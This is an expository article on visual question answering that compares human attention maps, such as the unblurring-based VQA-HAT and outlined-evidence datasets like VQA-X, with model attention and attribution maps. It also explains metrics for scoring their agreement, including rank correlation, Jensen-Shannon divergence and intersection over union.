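# Human attention maps for visual question answering compared with model attention

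## Visual question answering and the two kinds of attention

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a free-form question about an image. Given a photograph and a question such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", a model returns a short answer in ordinary words. Many VQA models contain an attention mechanism, a part of the network that gives each region of the image a weight before the model produces its answer. The mechanism is named after human attention, since people also use some parts of a picture and skip others when they answer a question. Since 2016, researchers have mapped which parts people use and compared these maps with maps of the model's weights, which look similar on the page but record something different.

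### The task and its scoring

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set the standard form of the task with a dataset of questions about 204,721 photographs from Microsoft's COCO collection of everyday scenes. Paid online workers wrote three questions for each photograph, 614,163 in all. They were told to write questions that any human could easily answer from the picture but that would stump a "smart robot" that could already recognise objects and scenes. Ten other people then answered each question in a brief phrase. Nearly 90% of the answers are single words, and about 38% of the questions are yes-or-no questions.

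People disagree even about simple questions ("white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be right), and the average question drew 2.7 different answers. A model's answer therefore earns credit according to how many of the ten people gave the same one:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

According to a footnote, Agrawal and colleagues average a model's score over every possible group of nine of the ten people, to keep models comparable with people. An answer that three people gave therefore scores 0.9 instead of full marks, because three of the ten groups leave out one of those people, where it scores only two thirds. Two matches score 0.6 and one match scores 0.3. The scoring ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, but otherwise the words must match exactly, so "happy" scores zero if everyone wrote "joyful".

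People score 83.30% by this measure, but those who saw only the question scored 40.81%. A neural network that also received only the question scored 50.39%, more than people without the image, because it had learned which answers are common. A version of the same network that received both the question and the image scored 57.75%, about seven points higher.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, traced the problem to regularities in the questions. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and answering "yes" to those that begin "Do you see a" scores 87%. To counter this, they built a second version of the dataset, VQA v2.0, which pairs most questions with two similar images that call for different answers. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, when trained only on the old data, scored 60.36% on the old questions and 54.22%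 on the new ones. VQA v2.0 was still the reference dataset in 2025, according to de Araújo, Maia and Pedrini (2025) in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets*, although research had shifted from models that pick from a fixed list of answers towards models that write free text.

### Inside a Stacked Attention Network

*Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He et al., 2015) introduced one of the first VQA models with an attention mechanism. The model is simple enough to follow from end to end.

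VGGNet, a standard convolutional neural network for image recognition, processes the image with its parameters kept fixed throughout. It takes the image rescaled to 448 by 448 pixels and produces a 14 by 14 grid of 196 cells, each corresponding to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. Each cell holds 512 numbers that describe its patch and, because earlier layers mix in neighbouring pixels, some of the surroundings. One more layer converts each cell's numbers into a vector $v_i$ of the same length as the question vector $v_Q$, which a second network produces from the words of the question.

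Each cell then gets a score that depends on the cell and on the question:

$$s_i = w \cdot \tanh(W_I v_i + W_Q v_Q + b)$$

Here $W_I$, $W_Q$, $w$ and $b$ are parameters learned in training, and tanh maps each entry to a value between -1 and 1. Because the formula includes the question, the same image patch can score high for one question and low for another.

A function called softmax turns the 196 scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

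$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If every cell has the same score, each gets a weight of about 0.005. If one cell's score is 5 higher than every other cell's, it gets 0.43 of the total weight. These weights form the model attention map. In general, a model attention map is a grid built from the weights that a model's attention layers give to each part of the image.

The model next multiplies each cell's vector by its weight, adds up the results, and adds the question vector:

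$$u = \sum_i p_i v_i + v_Q$$

Cells with weights near zero contribute almost nothing to $u$. A second attention layer, with its own trained parameters, repeats the procedure using $u$ in place of the question vector, which is why the network is called "stacked". For the question "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle", the weights in the first layer are spread over the basket, the bicycle and the dogs, while those in the second are concentrated on the dogs. A final softmax assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the dataset, and the model outputs the most probable one.

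The two-layer network scored 58.9% on the VQA test set. On a separate portion of the data, adding the second layer raised the score from 56.9% to 57.6%, and adding a third did not raise it further.

None of these steps uses information about where people look. In training, the model produces its probabilities, and the penalty is larger when the probability of the right answer is lower. An algorithm then adjusts all the trainable numbers to reduce the penalty. The attention weights change only as a by-product, and a shift of weight towards a cell is kept if it makes right answers more probable. If the colour of a court indicated the sport as reliably as a racket does, weight on the court would work just as well. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) describes attention in such models as an intermediate variable and calls it "simply fortuitous" that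 some of the maps make sense to a person.

### Two questions about one picture

The same researchers collected human attention maps for the VQA-HAT dataset by having people sharpen parts of a blurred image with the mouse to answer a question. For a picture of a player with a racket, people sharpened the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and the area around the player and the racket when asked "Which game is being played?" Since the picture was the same, the difference comes from the question.

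A human attention map is a grid over an image recording how much people used each part while answering a question. Because it records behaviour, it may include a region that someone sharpened but learned nothing from, or miss a part that gave away the answer while still blurred. The model's map shows weights taken directly from its computation. A weight shows only how much of a cell's vector went into a sum, not how later layers used that sum, so the model's map is not necessarily a more trustworthy account of how the answer came about than the human one.

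### Attention maps and attribution maps

Attribution maps take the later layers into account. An attribution map is a grid showing how much each part of the image affects the model's answer. Researchers compute it from gradients or by hiding parts of the image. In the second method, called occlusion, they cover one patch with grey, run the model again, note how far the probability of the original answer drops, and move on to the next patch. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) applied occlusion and a gradient method called guided backpropagation to a VQA model.

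In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed a gradient method that needs less computation because it avoids repeated runs. It takes the model's score for one answer, say "tennis", and calculates how much that score would change if each number in the last convolutional layer changed slightly. That layer has many overlapping grids, one for each visual feature. Averaging the changes over a grid gives the importance of its feature for "tennis". The method then adds the grids together, weighted by importance, and sets negative values to zero to produce a single coarse map. It works even for VQA models that have no attention layer, and a different answer to the same question can produce a different map.

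Attention and attribution maps can differ greatly for the same answer. *AnswerMap* (2026) compares them on Qwen3-VL-4B, a large vision-language model (a large language model that takes images as well as text and writes its answer word by word). The test took questions that the model had answered correctly, greyed out the top eight of 64 cells in a map, and asked again. On questions about writing in photographs, greying out the cells with the most attention changed 18.8% of the answers, compared with 48.8% for the top cells from occlusion, an attribution method, and 8.2% for random cells. On GQA, a dataset of questions about objects and their relations, the attention figure was 3.0%, below the 4.5% for random cells. The test favors occlusion because it repeats the operation that produced the occlusion map, but that does not explain why attention did worse than random cells on GQA.

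Newer models also make it less clear which weights the attention map should contain. The Stacked Attention Network has two sets of attention weights, while LLaVA-1.5, an open large vision-language model, has 1,024, each called a "head". In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) kept 71 of these heads when they mapped the evidence for the single word "sheep".

### Plausibility and faithfulness

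*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the plausibility of a model explanation from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what people find reasonable, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used to reach its answer. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble human ones. Comparing model attention maps with human ones also measures plausibility, so a high score shows that the model's map is plausible but does not establish whether it is faithful.

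Suppose a Stacked Attention Network receives the tennis picture with the question "What sport is this?". It gives the racket the most weight and answers "tennis". The map looks sensible, but the vector $u$ contains the question as well as the weighted image, and "tennis" is so often the right answer to questions with this opening that the question part alone may determine the answer. If the model still answers "tennis" when a baseball picture replaces the original, the map on the racket was plausible but unfaithful. Such cases arise easily because softmax weights add up to 1 whether or not the image affects the answer. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports similar behavior in LLaVA-RAD, a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. The model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, and researchers could still extract an attention map from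 it.

Attribution maps are not necessarily faithful to the model either. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew its maps each time. The guided backpropagation maps still outlined the bird in the picture after all the weights had been randomized. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, so those methods pass this particular test.

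*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) introduces a test of both faithfulness and plausibility. It suits models that receive region proposals (boxes drawn by an object detector) instead of the whole image. The model answers the same question three times, first with all the objects, then with only the relevant ones, and then with only the irrelevant ones. The model passes if the first two answers agree and the third differs. The third run is meant to catch models that would give the same answer whatever the image contained. The test is still indirect, since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available proxies for faithfulness make different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts.

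### What the comparisons ask

Das and colleagues wanted to know which image regions people use to answer questions and whether models attend to the same ones. Their results also raised the possibility that attending more like people may help a model answer accurately. The more accurate of the two models they tested (62.1% against 58.9%) was also slightly closer to the human maps. Two models are too few to establish this, but the idea is somewhat plausible, since a model that gives no weight to an informative region, such as one containing a racket, loses a useful clue.

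There were also early reasons for doubt. When Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their network's mistakes by hand, they found the weights on the wrong region in 22% of them and on the right region in 42%. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) gives an example of the same kind of network attending to snow and answering "summer". *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, by Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), found that maps like that can mislead users about whether an answer is correct. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, by Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), studied three more recent open models and found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was right, although masking the top 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. But concentration does not measure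 agreement with people, since a sharply focused map can be focused on the wrong thing. Comparisons with human maps therefore need to test whether models and people use the same regions of an image, and whether the models that come closer to people are also more accurate.

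## How people's maps were collected by unblurring images

Comparing models with people in general requires human attention maps for thousands of questions. Das and colleagues judged gaze too difficult and expensive to collect at that scale. SALICON, a 2015 project, had already shown that a mouse could be used in place of an eye tracker. Its participants moved the cursor over blurred photographs to wherever they wanted to look, but they had no question to answer. Das and colleagues added questions to create VQA-HAT. *VQA-MHUG* (2021), the paper that introduced a later gaze dataset, lists VQA-HAT under mouse tracking.

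### The task as a worker saw it

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people a fixed sum for each short task. Each worker saw a question and a blurred, low-resolution photograph, and could sharpen part of the photograph by dragging the mouse over it. One stroke sharpened the area only a little, and further strokes over the same place made it clearer.

Das and colleagues started from a blurred picture so that workers could get a rough idea of the scene and choose sensibly where to sharpen. In a blurred tennis picture, for example, a worker might make out a figure on a flat surface and go straight to the figure's hands. The researchers made the sharpening gradual because they expected workers to explore with a few light strokes and then concentrate on the part that held the answer. The attention map includes both kinds of stroke.

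### Three versions of the interface

In pilot studies, Das and colleagues tried three versions, which differed in how much the worker knew.

The first version showed the blurred picture and the question, and the worker typed an answer. Of the three versions, this is the closest to the task a VQA model performs. Some workers lightly sharpened large areas in search of the answer. Many stopped too early because, without the answer or a sharp picture, they couldn't tell when they had seen enough. For example, if a picture shows three players and the question is "How many players are visible in the image?", a worker might sharpen a region with two of them, type "2" and never uncover the third. Both the answer and the map would then miss a player. Das and colleagues saw this with questions that begin "How many" or "Is there", which workers often got wrong.

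The second version also showed the correct answer. Workers now had to sharpen as few regions as possible while still letting someone else answer the question from the result. This fixed the counting problem, since a worker who knows there are three players keeps sharpening until the third one appears.

The third version added the original, sharp photograph. This made the task confusing, even though these workers had the most information and should in principle have produced the most accurate maps. They could already see the whole picture and the answer, and had to imagine another person who could see neither.

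### Checking the maps with new people

To choose between the versions, Das and colleagues showed the partly sharpened pictures to a second group of people and asked them the questions. These people would tend to answer wrongly if a map left out something important. They scored 75.2% with pictures from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the original photographs. The second version came closest to the originals, so Das and colleagues used it for the whole dataset. The third probably did worst because people who have just seen the sharp picture find it hard to judge how little a blurred one shows.

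The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so part of the second version's 3.5-point lead over the first may be chance. The test catches maps that reveal too little, but a worker who sharpened the entire photograph would have passed it easily. The paper also gives no score for people who saw the blurred picture with nothing sharpened, which would have been useful because people can answer many VQA questions correctly without any picture. The check makes it likely that the maps seldom miss something essential, but it is much weaker evidence that everything in them mattered.

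VQA-HAT covers 58,475 question-image pairs from the VQA training set (about 24% of it) and 1,374 from the validation set (about 1%). About 800 workers completed roughly 20,000 tasks. Das and colleagues collected three maps for each validation pair to measure how much people agree with one another, and the average agreement, 0.623, is the human ceiling. They compared models with people only on the validation pairs, so the dataset's best-known results come from those 1,374 pairs.

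### What the maps record

People create every part of a VQA-HAT map by choosing where to move the mouse. Their eyes may jump to a bright object for no particular reason, but they are less likely to scrub over it several times. The maps are therefore closer to a record of what people thought was worth seeing than of where their eyes went.

These workers also knew the answer. The published version of the paper calls the task "a verification task as opposed to actual question answering". In the example of the three players, someone who has to count them must also check the rest of the field for a fourth, and those checks are part of reaching the answer. A worker who already knows the number can stop at the third player and leave the rest of the field blurred. The resulting map omits those checks, so it is a slightly odd standard for a model, which has to find the answer without being told it.

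Later work on charts gives some idea of what maps look like when people do not know the answer. For *SalChartQA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 165 Mechanical Turk workers answer 6,000 questions about 3,000 charts. The workers used BubbleView, a tool in which each click reveals a small circle and the next click blurs it again. The blur made all labels unreadable. Workers typed their own answers, as in the first version of Das and colleagues' interface. Many answers were wrong. In the six examples the paper illustrates, between 37.5% and 86.7% of answers were correct.

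Right and wrong answers seem to come with different maps. In *Tell Me Without Telling Me* (2025), people used the same tool while taking a chart-reading test. Those who answered correctly concentrated on fewer regions and uncovered them more intensely, while the maps for wrong answers overlapped little with one another. VQA-HAT cannot show such a difference because its workers were shown the correct answer. For the same reason, its maps probably agree with each other more than maps from people who had to find the answer themselves, although nobody has measured this on the VQA photographs.

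Workers earned a fixed sum per task, so finishing quickly raised their hourly pay. Das and colleagues counted on this to discourage unnecessary sharpening, but quick work can also be careless. A wrong answer could have revealed a careless worker in the first version, but workers in the second version did not have to give an answer. The 78.7% score suggests that carelessness was not a serious problem on average, but it doesn't show that any single map was made carefully.

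### How much of the image is enough

The instruction to sharpen "as few regions as possible" sounds precise, but Das and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what the ideal map would be. Call a region sufficient if a person who sees only that region can answer the question correctly. For "What animal is present in the picture?", the region covering the cat is sufficient. So is the cat plus the sofa, and so is any other region that includes the cat:

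$$\text{if } R \text{ is sufficient and } R \subseteq S, \text{ then } S \text{ is sufficient}$$

The whole photograph is sufficient to answer any question that can be answered from it, so sufficiency alone is a very weak requirement. Ideally, a region would also be necessary, meaning that it is the smallest one that still shows enough to answer the question.

No such region stands out among pixels. Suppose the cat takes up 10,000 pixels and someone blacks out a random half of them. A person would very likely still recognise a cat, and would probably recognise it from the other half too, even though the two halves share no pixels. One could keep removing pixels until the cat became unrecognisable, but the pixels left at the end would depend on the order of removal. Das and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and do not say what units would make it meaningful.

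If a worker sharpens a cat's head and a model gives most weight to its body, the two maps disagree, although either region may be enough to answer the question. Low agreement therefore does not prove that a model failed to use relevant evidence, since it may have used a different region that was just as informative.

Whole objects are the obvious candidates for better units, but they do not suit every question. With objects, the smallest sufficient set for the animal question is the cat. However, "What colour are the cat's eyes?" needs much less than a whole cat, and "Is it sunny?" may not concern an object at all.

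### Marking evidence in a sharp picture

Other researchers showed people the unblurred photograph with the question and its answer, and asked them to mark the evidence for the answer.

In *VQS*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2017) had annotators select the objects that answered each question, using outlines that already came with the COCO photographs. On average, they chose 1.6 of 6.7 outlines. If the evidence was smaller than any outlined object, such as a ring on a finger or a restaurant's logo, they drew a box around it.

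Annotators followed several rules for cases where people might reasonably select different objects. For "How many" questions, the number of selected objects had to match the answer, but for numbers above three, one box around the whole group was enough. For questions about an activity, annotators selected everything involved, such as both the rider and the motorcycle. For "What is on the bench next to woman?", they selected only the purse. A VQA-HAT worker would have had good reason to sharpen the woman and the bench as well, because somebody else had to be able to answer the question from the resulting image.

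Gan and colleagues first used Mechanical Turk workers, who agreed well about objects and people but not about activities. The workers also ticked two buttons too often, one for "the whole image is needed" and one for "the question is ambiguous". These were the quickest ways to finish, which suggests that pay per task encouraged their overuse, though Gan and colleagues do not say so. They then switched to ten students, trained them in person, paid them by the hour and went over the first 100 images with them as a group. This made the annotations more consistent, but some of that consistency comes from rules the group agreed on rather than from people seeing the same evidence.

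The best-known dataset of marked evidence is VQA-X, which Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built in *Multimodal Explanations* to study how models explain their answers. It has 32,886 question-answer pairs about 28,180 images, along with 41,817 explanations written by people. One explains that the people in a picture can arrest someone because "they are Vancouver police". Only part of the validation and test data has marked regions. For each image in that part, three Mechanical Turk workers outlined whatever "most prominently" justified the answer, producing 6,000 annotations in all. Park and colleagues favoured questions that earlier annotators thought a person had to be at least nine years old to answer, because simpler questions, such as the colour of a banana, leave little to explain.

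A third dataset, VizWiz-VQA-Grounding, starts from questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken themselves. According to de Araújo and colleagues, its makers removed questions that had no visible evidence or that could refer to several regions, and then had selected Mechanical Turk workers outline the region showing the most common answer. TextVQA-X extends the approach of VQA-X to writing in photographs, with 18,096 questions about 11,681 images. The main datasets differ in what people saw and did:

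| Dataset | Picture | Answer shown | What people did | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-HAT | Blurred photograph | Yes | Sharpened regions by dragging | 59,849 question-image pairs |
| SalChartQA | Blurred chart | No | Revealed small circles by clicking | 6,000 questions, 74,340 answers |
| VQS | Sharp photograph | Yes | Chose ready-made outlines or drew boxes | 96,508 questions, 37,868 images |
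| VQA-X | Sharp photograph | Yes | Outlined the evidence | 6,000 annotations, three per image |
| VizWiz-VQA-Grounding | Sharp photograph | Yes | Outlined the evidence | 9,998 questions |

### How marking differs from unblurring

Gan and colleagues, who made VQS, criticised the VQA-HAT maps as small and rough, with parts of objects mixed up with background. For "what color is the ball?", VQS contains the exact outline of the ball, while the VQA-HAT map is a smudge over it. Park and colleagues, who made VQA-X, objected that people who unblur a picture will uncover irrelevant regions along the way. For instance, a person asked for the name of a restaurant may look at several other buildings before finding the right one.

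Whether these are faults depends on what the maps are for. A worker told to sharpen as little as possible should sharpen only part of a ball if that is enough to show its colour. An outline of the whole ball shows which object the answer is about, but not how much of it anyone needed to see. The other buildings belong in the map if it is meant to record how somebody found the restaurant, and are noise if it is meant only to show where the restaurant is.

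*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the VQA-X paper, notes that people's explanations do not necessarily match their initial reasoning, and separates explanations that reflect how a decision was made from those that justify it afterwards. An outline drawn on a sharp picture, with the answer given, is a justification, because the person has already seen everything and can leave out whatever does not fit the answer. A VQA-HAT worker also knew the answer but still had to find the evidence in a blurred picture, so those maps fall somewhere between a search and a justification. Outlines also share the problem of sufficient regions. For the question "Is it cloudy?", Park and colleagues were unsure whether a good map should cover the entire sky or a few patches of it.

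In *Grid Labeling*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly, again on charts. They gave each participant the same 18 charts and one of four tools: BubbleView, a freehand drawing tool, or one of two grids whose cells people selected by clicking. BubbleView took the least time per chart. The grids generally needed fewer people before the pooled map stabilized, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign of less noise. The grid with cells fitted to each chart's layout did best on every measure of similarity except rank correlation, the measure most VQA comparisons use.

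However, the instructions differed as well as the tools. People using BubbleView only had to answer the question, while the others had to mark what was important for answering it. Grids also make agreement easier, since two people with slightly different spots in mind will often click the same cell. The experiment supports the view that marking gives more uniform maps than unblurring, but it cannot separate the effect of the blur from the effect of the instructions.

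There is no comparable figure for photographs. Park and colleagues did not measure how well their VQA-X outlines agree with VQA-HAT, because the two datasets shared only nine question-answer pairs in the 2016 version. In 2018 they still considered a thorough comparison "not viable". In the few examples they printed side by side, the VQA-X outlines follow the objects more closely and include less background.

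They did report how well one model's maps matched each dataset. The rank correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and is higher when two maps rank the cells of an image in a more similar order, was 0.342 with VQA-X and 0.396 with VQA-HAT. These similar numbers don't show that the two kinds of human map are much alike, because they come from different questions about different pictures. Even for a single picture, two human maps that each have a correlation of 0.4 with the same model map can have a correlation with each other anywhere from about -0.68 to 1.

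## How agreement between two maps is scored

Das and colleagues scored agreement between human and model attention maps with rank correlation. Most later VQA comparisons copied their procedure, including those by Park and colleagues, those in *VQA-MHUG* and those in Sikarwar and Kreiman's *On the Efficacy of Co-Attention Transformer Layers in Visual Question Answering* (2022). A score such as 0.3 means little unless it is compared with the scores of a random map, another person's map and a blob in the middle of the picture.

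### Ranking the cells

Researchers first shrink both maps to 14 by 14, the grid size of the Stacked Attention Network. They then rank the 196 cells of each map from most to least attention and correlate the two sets of ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$, and $n$ is the number of cells, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical orders score 1 and exactly reversed orders score -1. The formula assumes that no two cells in a map have the same weight.

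Suppose a tennis photograph is divided into only six regions, and a person and a model both answer "What sport is this?" The weights below are invented.

| Region | Human weight | Human rank | Model weight | Model rank | Squared difference | Model weight, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 | 4 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Player | 0.25 | 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 0.360 |
| Ball | 0.15 | 3 | 0.35 | 1 | 4 | 0.490 |
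| Court | 0.10 | 4 | 0.04 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |
| Net | 0.06 | 5 | 0.15 | 3 | 4 | 0.090 |
| Crowd | 0.04 | 6 | 0.06 | 5 | 1 | 0.014 |

The squared differences add up to 22, of which the racket contributes 9. The correlation is therefore 1 - 132/210, or about 0.37.

Models that receive region proposals need an extra step because their weights belong to boxes, not cells. *VQA-MHUG* divides each box's weight by the size of the box and assigns the result to the area the box covers. Without the division, a large box would put its full weight on every part of a wide area, which could change the ranking.

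### Why the order and not the weights

The last column of the table shows the model's map sharpened by halving the softmax's "temperature". The temperature is a number that divides every score before the softmax turns the scores into weights. Halving it has the same effect as squaring every weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The ball now has nearly half of the weight and the court has almost none, but the regions stay in the same order, so the rank correlation is still 0.37. Pearson's correlation, which uses the weights themselves, drops from 0.18 to 0.14.

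Das and colleagues chose an order-based measure so that a model's score would not depend on how peaked or diffuse its map was, which a single parameter can change.

The drawback of rank correlation is that every step in the ranking counts the same, whether it separates two important cells or two patches of empty sky, so most of the score comes from the many cells that hold little attention. For example, if a model map matches the human order on all 196 cells, swapping its most and least attended cells lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.94, even though the model now ranks the most important cell last.

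### Cells that nobody sharpened

Ties are a further problem in VQA-HAT. Workers had to sharpen as little of the image as possible, so a typical map may contain many untouched cells, which all have a weight of zero and therefore tie in rank. A model's softmax weights are never exactly zero, so its map still orders these cells.

Das and colleagues broke ties in the human maps by adding random noise of about $10^{-14}$, and averaged the results over three trials. This noise is too small to reorder the cells that people sharpened, but it puts the untouched cells in a random order that no model can predict.

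How much this costs a good model follows from Spearman's formula. (What follows is a derivation, not a published finding.) Suppose $m$ of the $n$ cells tie in the human map, and a model ranks all the other cells perfectly and places the tied ones below them. The other cells then add nothing to the sum of squared differences. The tied cells fill the last $m$ places in both rankings, in unrelated orders. Two unrelated orders of $m$ items have an expected correlation of zero, and for the formula to give zero, their squared differences must add up to $m(m^2-1)/6$ on average. Putting this sum into the formula for all $n$ cells gives

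$$E[\rho] = 1 - \frac{m(m^2-1)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If a worker left 150 of the 196 cells untouched, the expected score is about 0.55, even though the human map contains no evidence of a model error. The expected score is 0.87 with 100 untouched cells and 0.23 with 180. Averaging over three trials makes the score steadier but does not raise its expected value.

A common alternative is to give tied cells the average of the ranks they share and apply Pearson's formula to the ranks. By the same reasoning, the model with 150 untouched cells would score the square root of 0.55, or about 0.74. So the same two maps can score 0.55 or 0.74 depending on how researchers treat ties.

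Das and colleagues do not report how many cells their workers usually left untouched, so the real loss is unknown, but it probably varies with the question. Workers need to sharpen less of the image to answer a question about a ring on a finger than one about a whole street, so the map for the ring has more ties and a lower maximum score. Ties alone could therefore make a model seem to agree less with people on questions about small objects.

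### What to compare a raw score with

Chance level is the score of a map unrelated to the image. For rank correlation it is zero, and Das and colleagues' random maps averaged 0.000. On a single image, the correlation between two random orderings of 196 cells typically differs from zero by about 0.07, and correlations between real maps vary more because neighbouring cells tend to have similar weights. A correlation of 0.1 on one image is therefore weak evidence that the maps agree, but an average of 0.1 over the 1,374 validation pairs is well above chance.

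Other measures have a chance level that is harder to guess. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) studied eight measures on 300 photographs that 39 people had viewed freely for two seconds each. Saliency models predict where people look in an image. One of the measures takes the smaller of the two maps' weights at each pixel and adds these up, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical maps. A completely uniform map scored 0.33, so treating zero as the chance level would overstate how well a map matches where people looked.

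People disagree with one another about where to look, so the level of agreement between them, the human ceiling, marks the upper end of the scale. It would be odd to expect a model to agree with people better than they agree among themselves. Comparing a model's score with this ceiling also partly accounts for ties, since untouched cells lower the agreement between two people too.

Ceilings differ a great deal between datasets. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares each person's eye-tracking map with everyone else's on a grid of 256 by 256, and finds a ceiling of only 0.272 for one viewing task and 0.248 for another. It therefore reports each model's score as a percentage of the ceiling, after applying Fisher's transformation, which makes correlations easier to average:

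$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The same raw correlation can be respectable on one dataset and poor on another, because the ceilings differ. For example, a correlation of 0.20 would be 74% of the 0.272 ceiling but only 32% of the VQA-HAT ceiling of 0.623.

A model can score above the ceiling. Suppose each person's ranking consists of a shared pattern plus independent noise. If two people's rankings correlate at 0.623, a model that had learned only the shared pattern could correlate with each of them at the square root of that, about 0.79. Averaging several people's maps before scoring the model, as *GLIMPSE* (2025) does with at least three maps per question, removes some of the noise and makes the ceiling even easier to exceed. A model's score against an averaged map is therefore not quite comparable with a ceiling computed from pairs of individuals.

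A centre-only baseline is the same blob in the middle of every picture. People's maps tend to concentrate there, so the blob scores well above chance (0.458 on VQA-HAT) without using the image or the question. In the free-viewing data of Bylinskii and colleagues, it scored higher on the overlap measure (0.45) than a single viewer's map did (0.38). A model that beats chance but not this baseline may have learned only that photographers put their subject in the middle.

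The measure itself can correct for the tendency to look at the centre. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a map gives a higher weight to a point where someone looked than to a random point elsewhere, so chance is 0.5. The shuffled version takes the comparison points from places where people looked in other pictures, which are mostly central. The centre-only map scored 0.78 on the ordinary version and 0.51 on the shuffled one. But the shuffled version also lowers the score of a model that attends to the centre for a good reason, such as a cat sitting there, so reporting the centre-only baseline separately is arguably safer.

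### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The measures that use the weights themselves treat each map as a probability distribution, with weights that add up to 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard choice, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two maps' weights. A score of 0 is perfect, and higher scores are worse. The score becomes very large when one map has a weight near zero where the other does not. In the data of Bylinskii and colleagues, a uniform map scored 2.09 and a real viewer's map scored 6.19, because a single viewer's map leaves so much of the picture empty. Maps made by unblurring would score badly for the same reason.

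Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids it by comparing each map with the average of the two. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the human and model weights of cell $i$, and $a_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$, then

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{a_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{a_i}$$

A cell with zero weight in one map adds nothing to that map's sum. The average $a_i$ is zero only if both weights are zero, so the score is always finite. It is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps with no nonzero cells in common, so a lower score means closer agreement, unlike with a correlation.

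For the six tennis regions, the divergence is 0.13. Sharpening the model weights raises it to 0.24 but leaves the rank correlation at 0.37. The two measures can therefore disagree when the model ranks the regions correctly but its weights are too concentrated on a few regions or too evenly spread.

Two maps can also have a low rank correlation when their divergence is close to perfect. Suppose both maps have 99% of their weight on the same 16 cells, in the same proportions, and the last 1% spread over the other 180 cells in unrelated orders. The divergence is below 0.01, but the expected rank correlation is only 0.23. For judging whether a model uses the same evidence as a person, divergence seems the better measure here, since the order of 180 nearly empty cells hardly matters.

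*VQA-MHUG* reports both measures against people's gaze and shows a smaller disagreement between them. The rank correlations of two models, Pythia and BAN, do not differ significantly (0.584 and 0.582). But BAN's divergence is significantly lower (0.469 against 0.479), so by that measure its attention is slightly closer to people's.

### Overlap

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions, $H$ and $M$, by dividing the area they share by the area that either covers:

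$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}$$

Intersection over union suits datasets such as VQA-X, where people outlined the evidence. A graded map first needs a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the score a lot. In the tennis example, the person's top region is the racket and the model's is the ball, so the overlap is 0 when only the top region counts. It rises to 0.33 for the top two regions, 0.50 for the top three and 0.60 for the top four.

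A "soft" version needs no cut-off. It adds up the smaller of the two weights in each cell and divides by the sum of the larger ones. For the tennis regions this gives 0.64/1.36, or 0.47, and sharpening the model's map lowers it to 0.35. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports soft overlaps of about 0.01 for two large models, but it is hard to tell how bad that is without the score of a random map or another person's map.

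Overlap and rank correlation differ most when a model ranks a person's top cells just below its own. Suppose a model matches the human order on all 196 cells, except that it swaps the person's top five cells with the next five. The rank correlation is 0.9998, but the IoU of the two top fives is zero. IoU also falls when the two selections differ in size. If a model selects 10 cells that all lie within a person's 40, the IoU is only 0.25.

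Neither IoU nor Jensen-Shannon divergence accounts for distance. If a person puts all the weight on a cat's head and a model puts it all on the body, the model gets the worst possible score on both measures, the same as if it had chosen the opposite corner of the room. Park and colleagues therefore added Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how much weight must be moved, and how far, to turn one map into the other.

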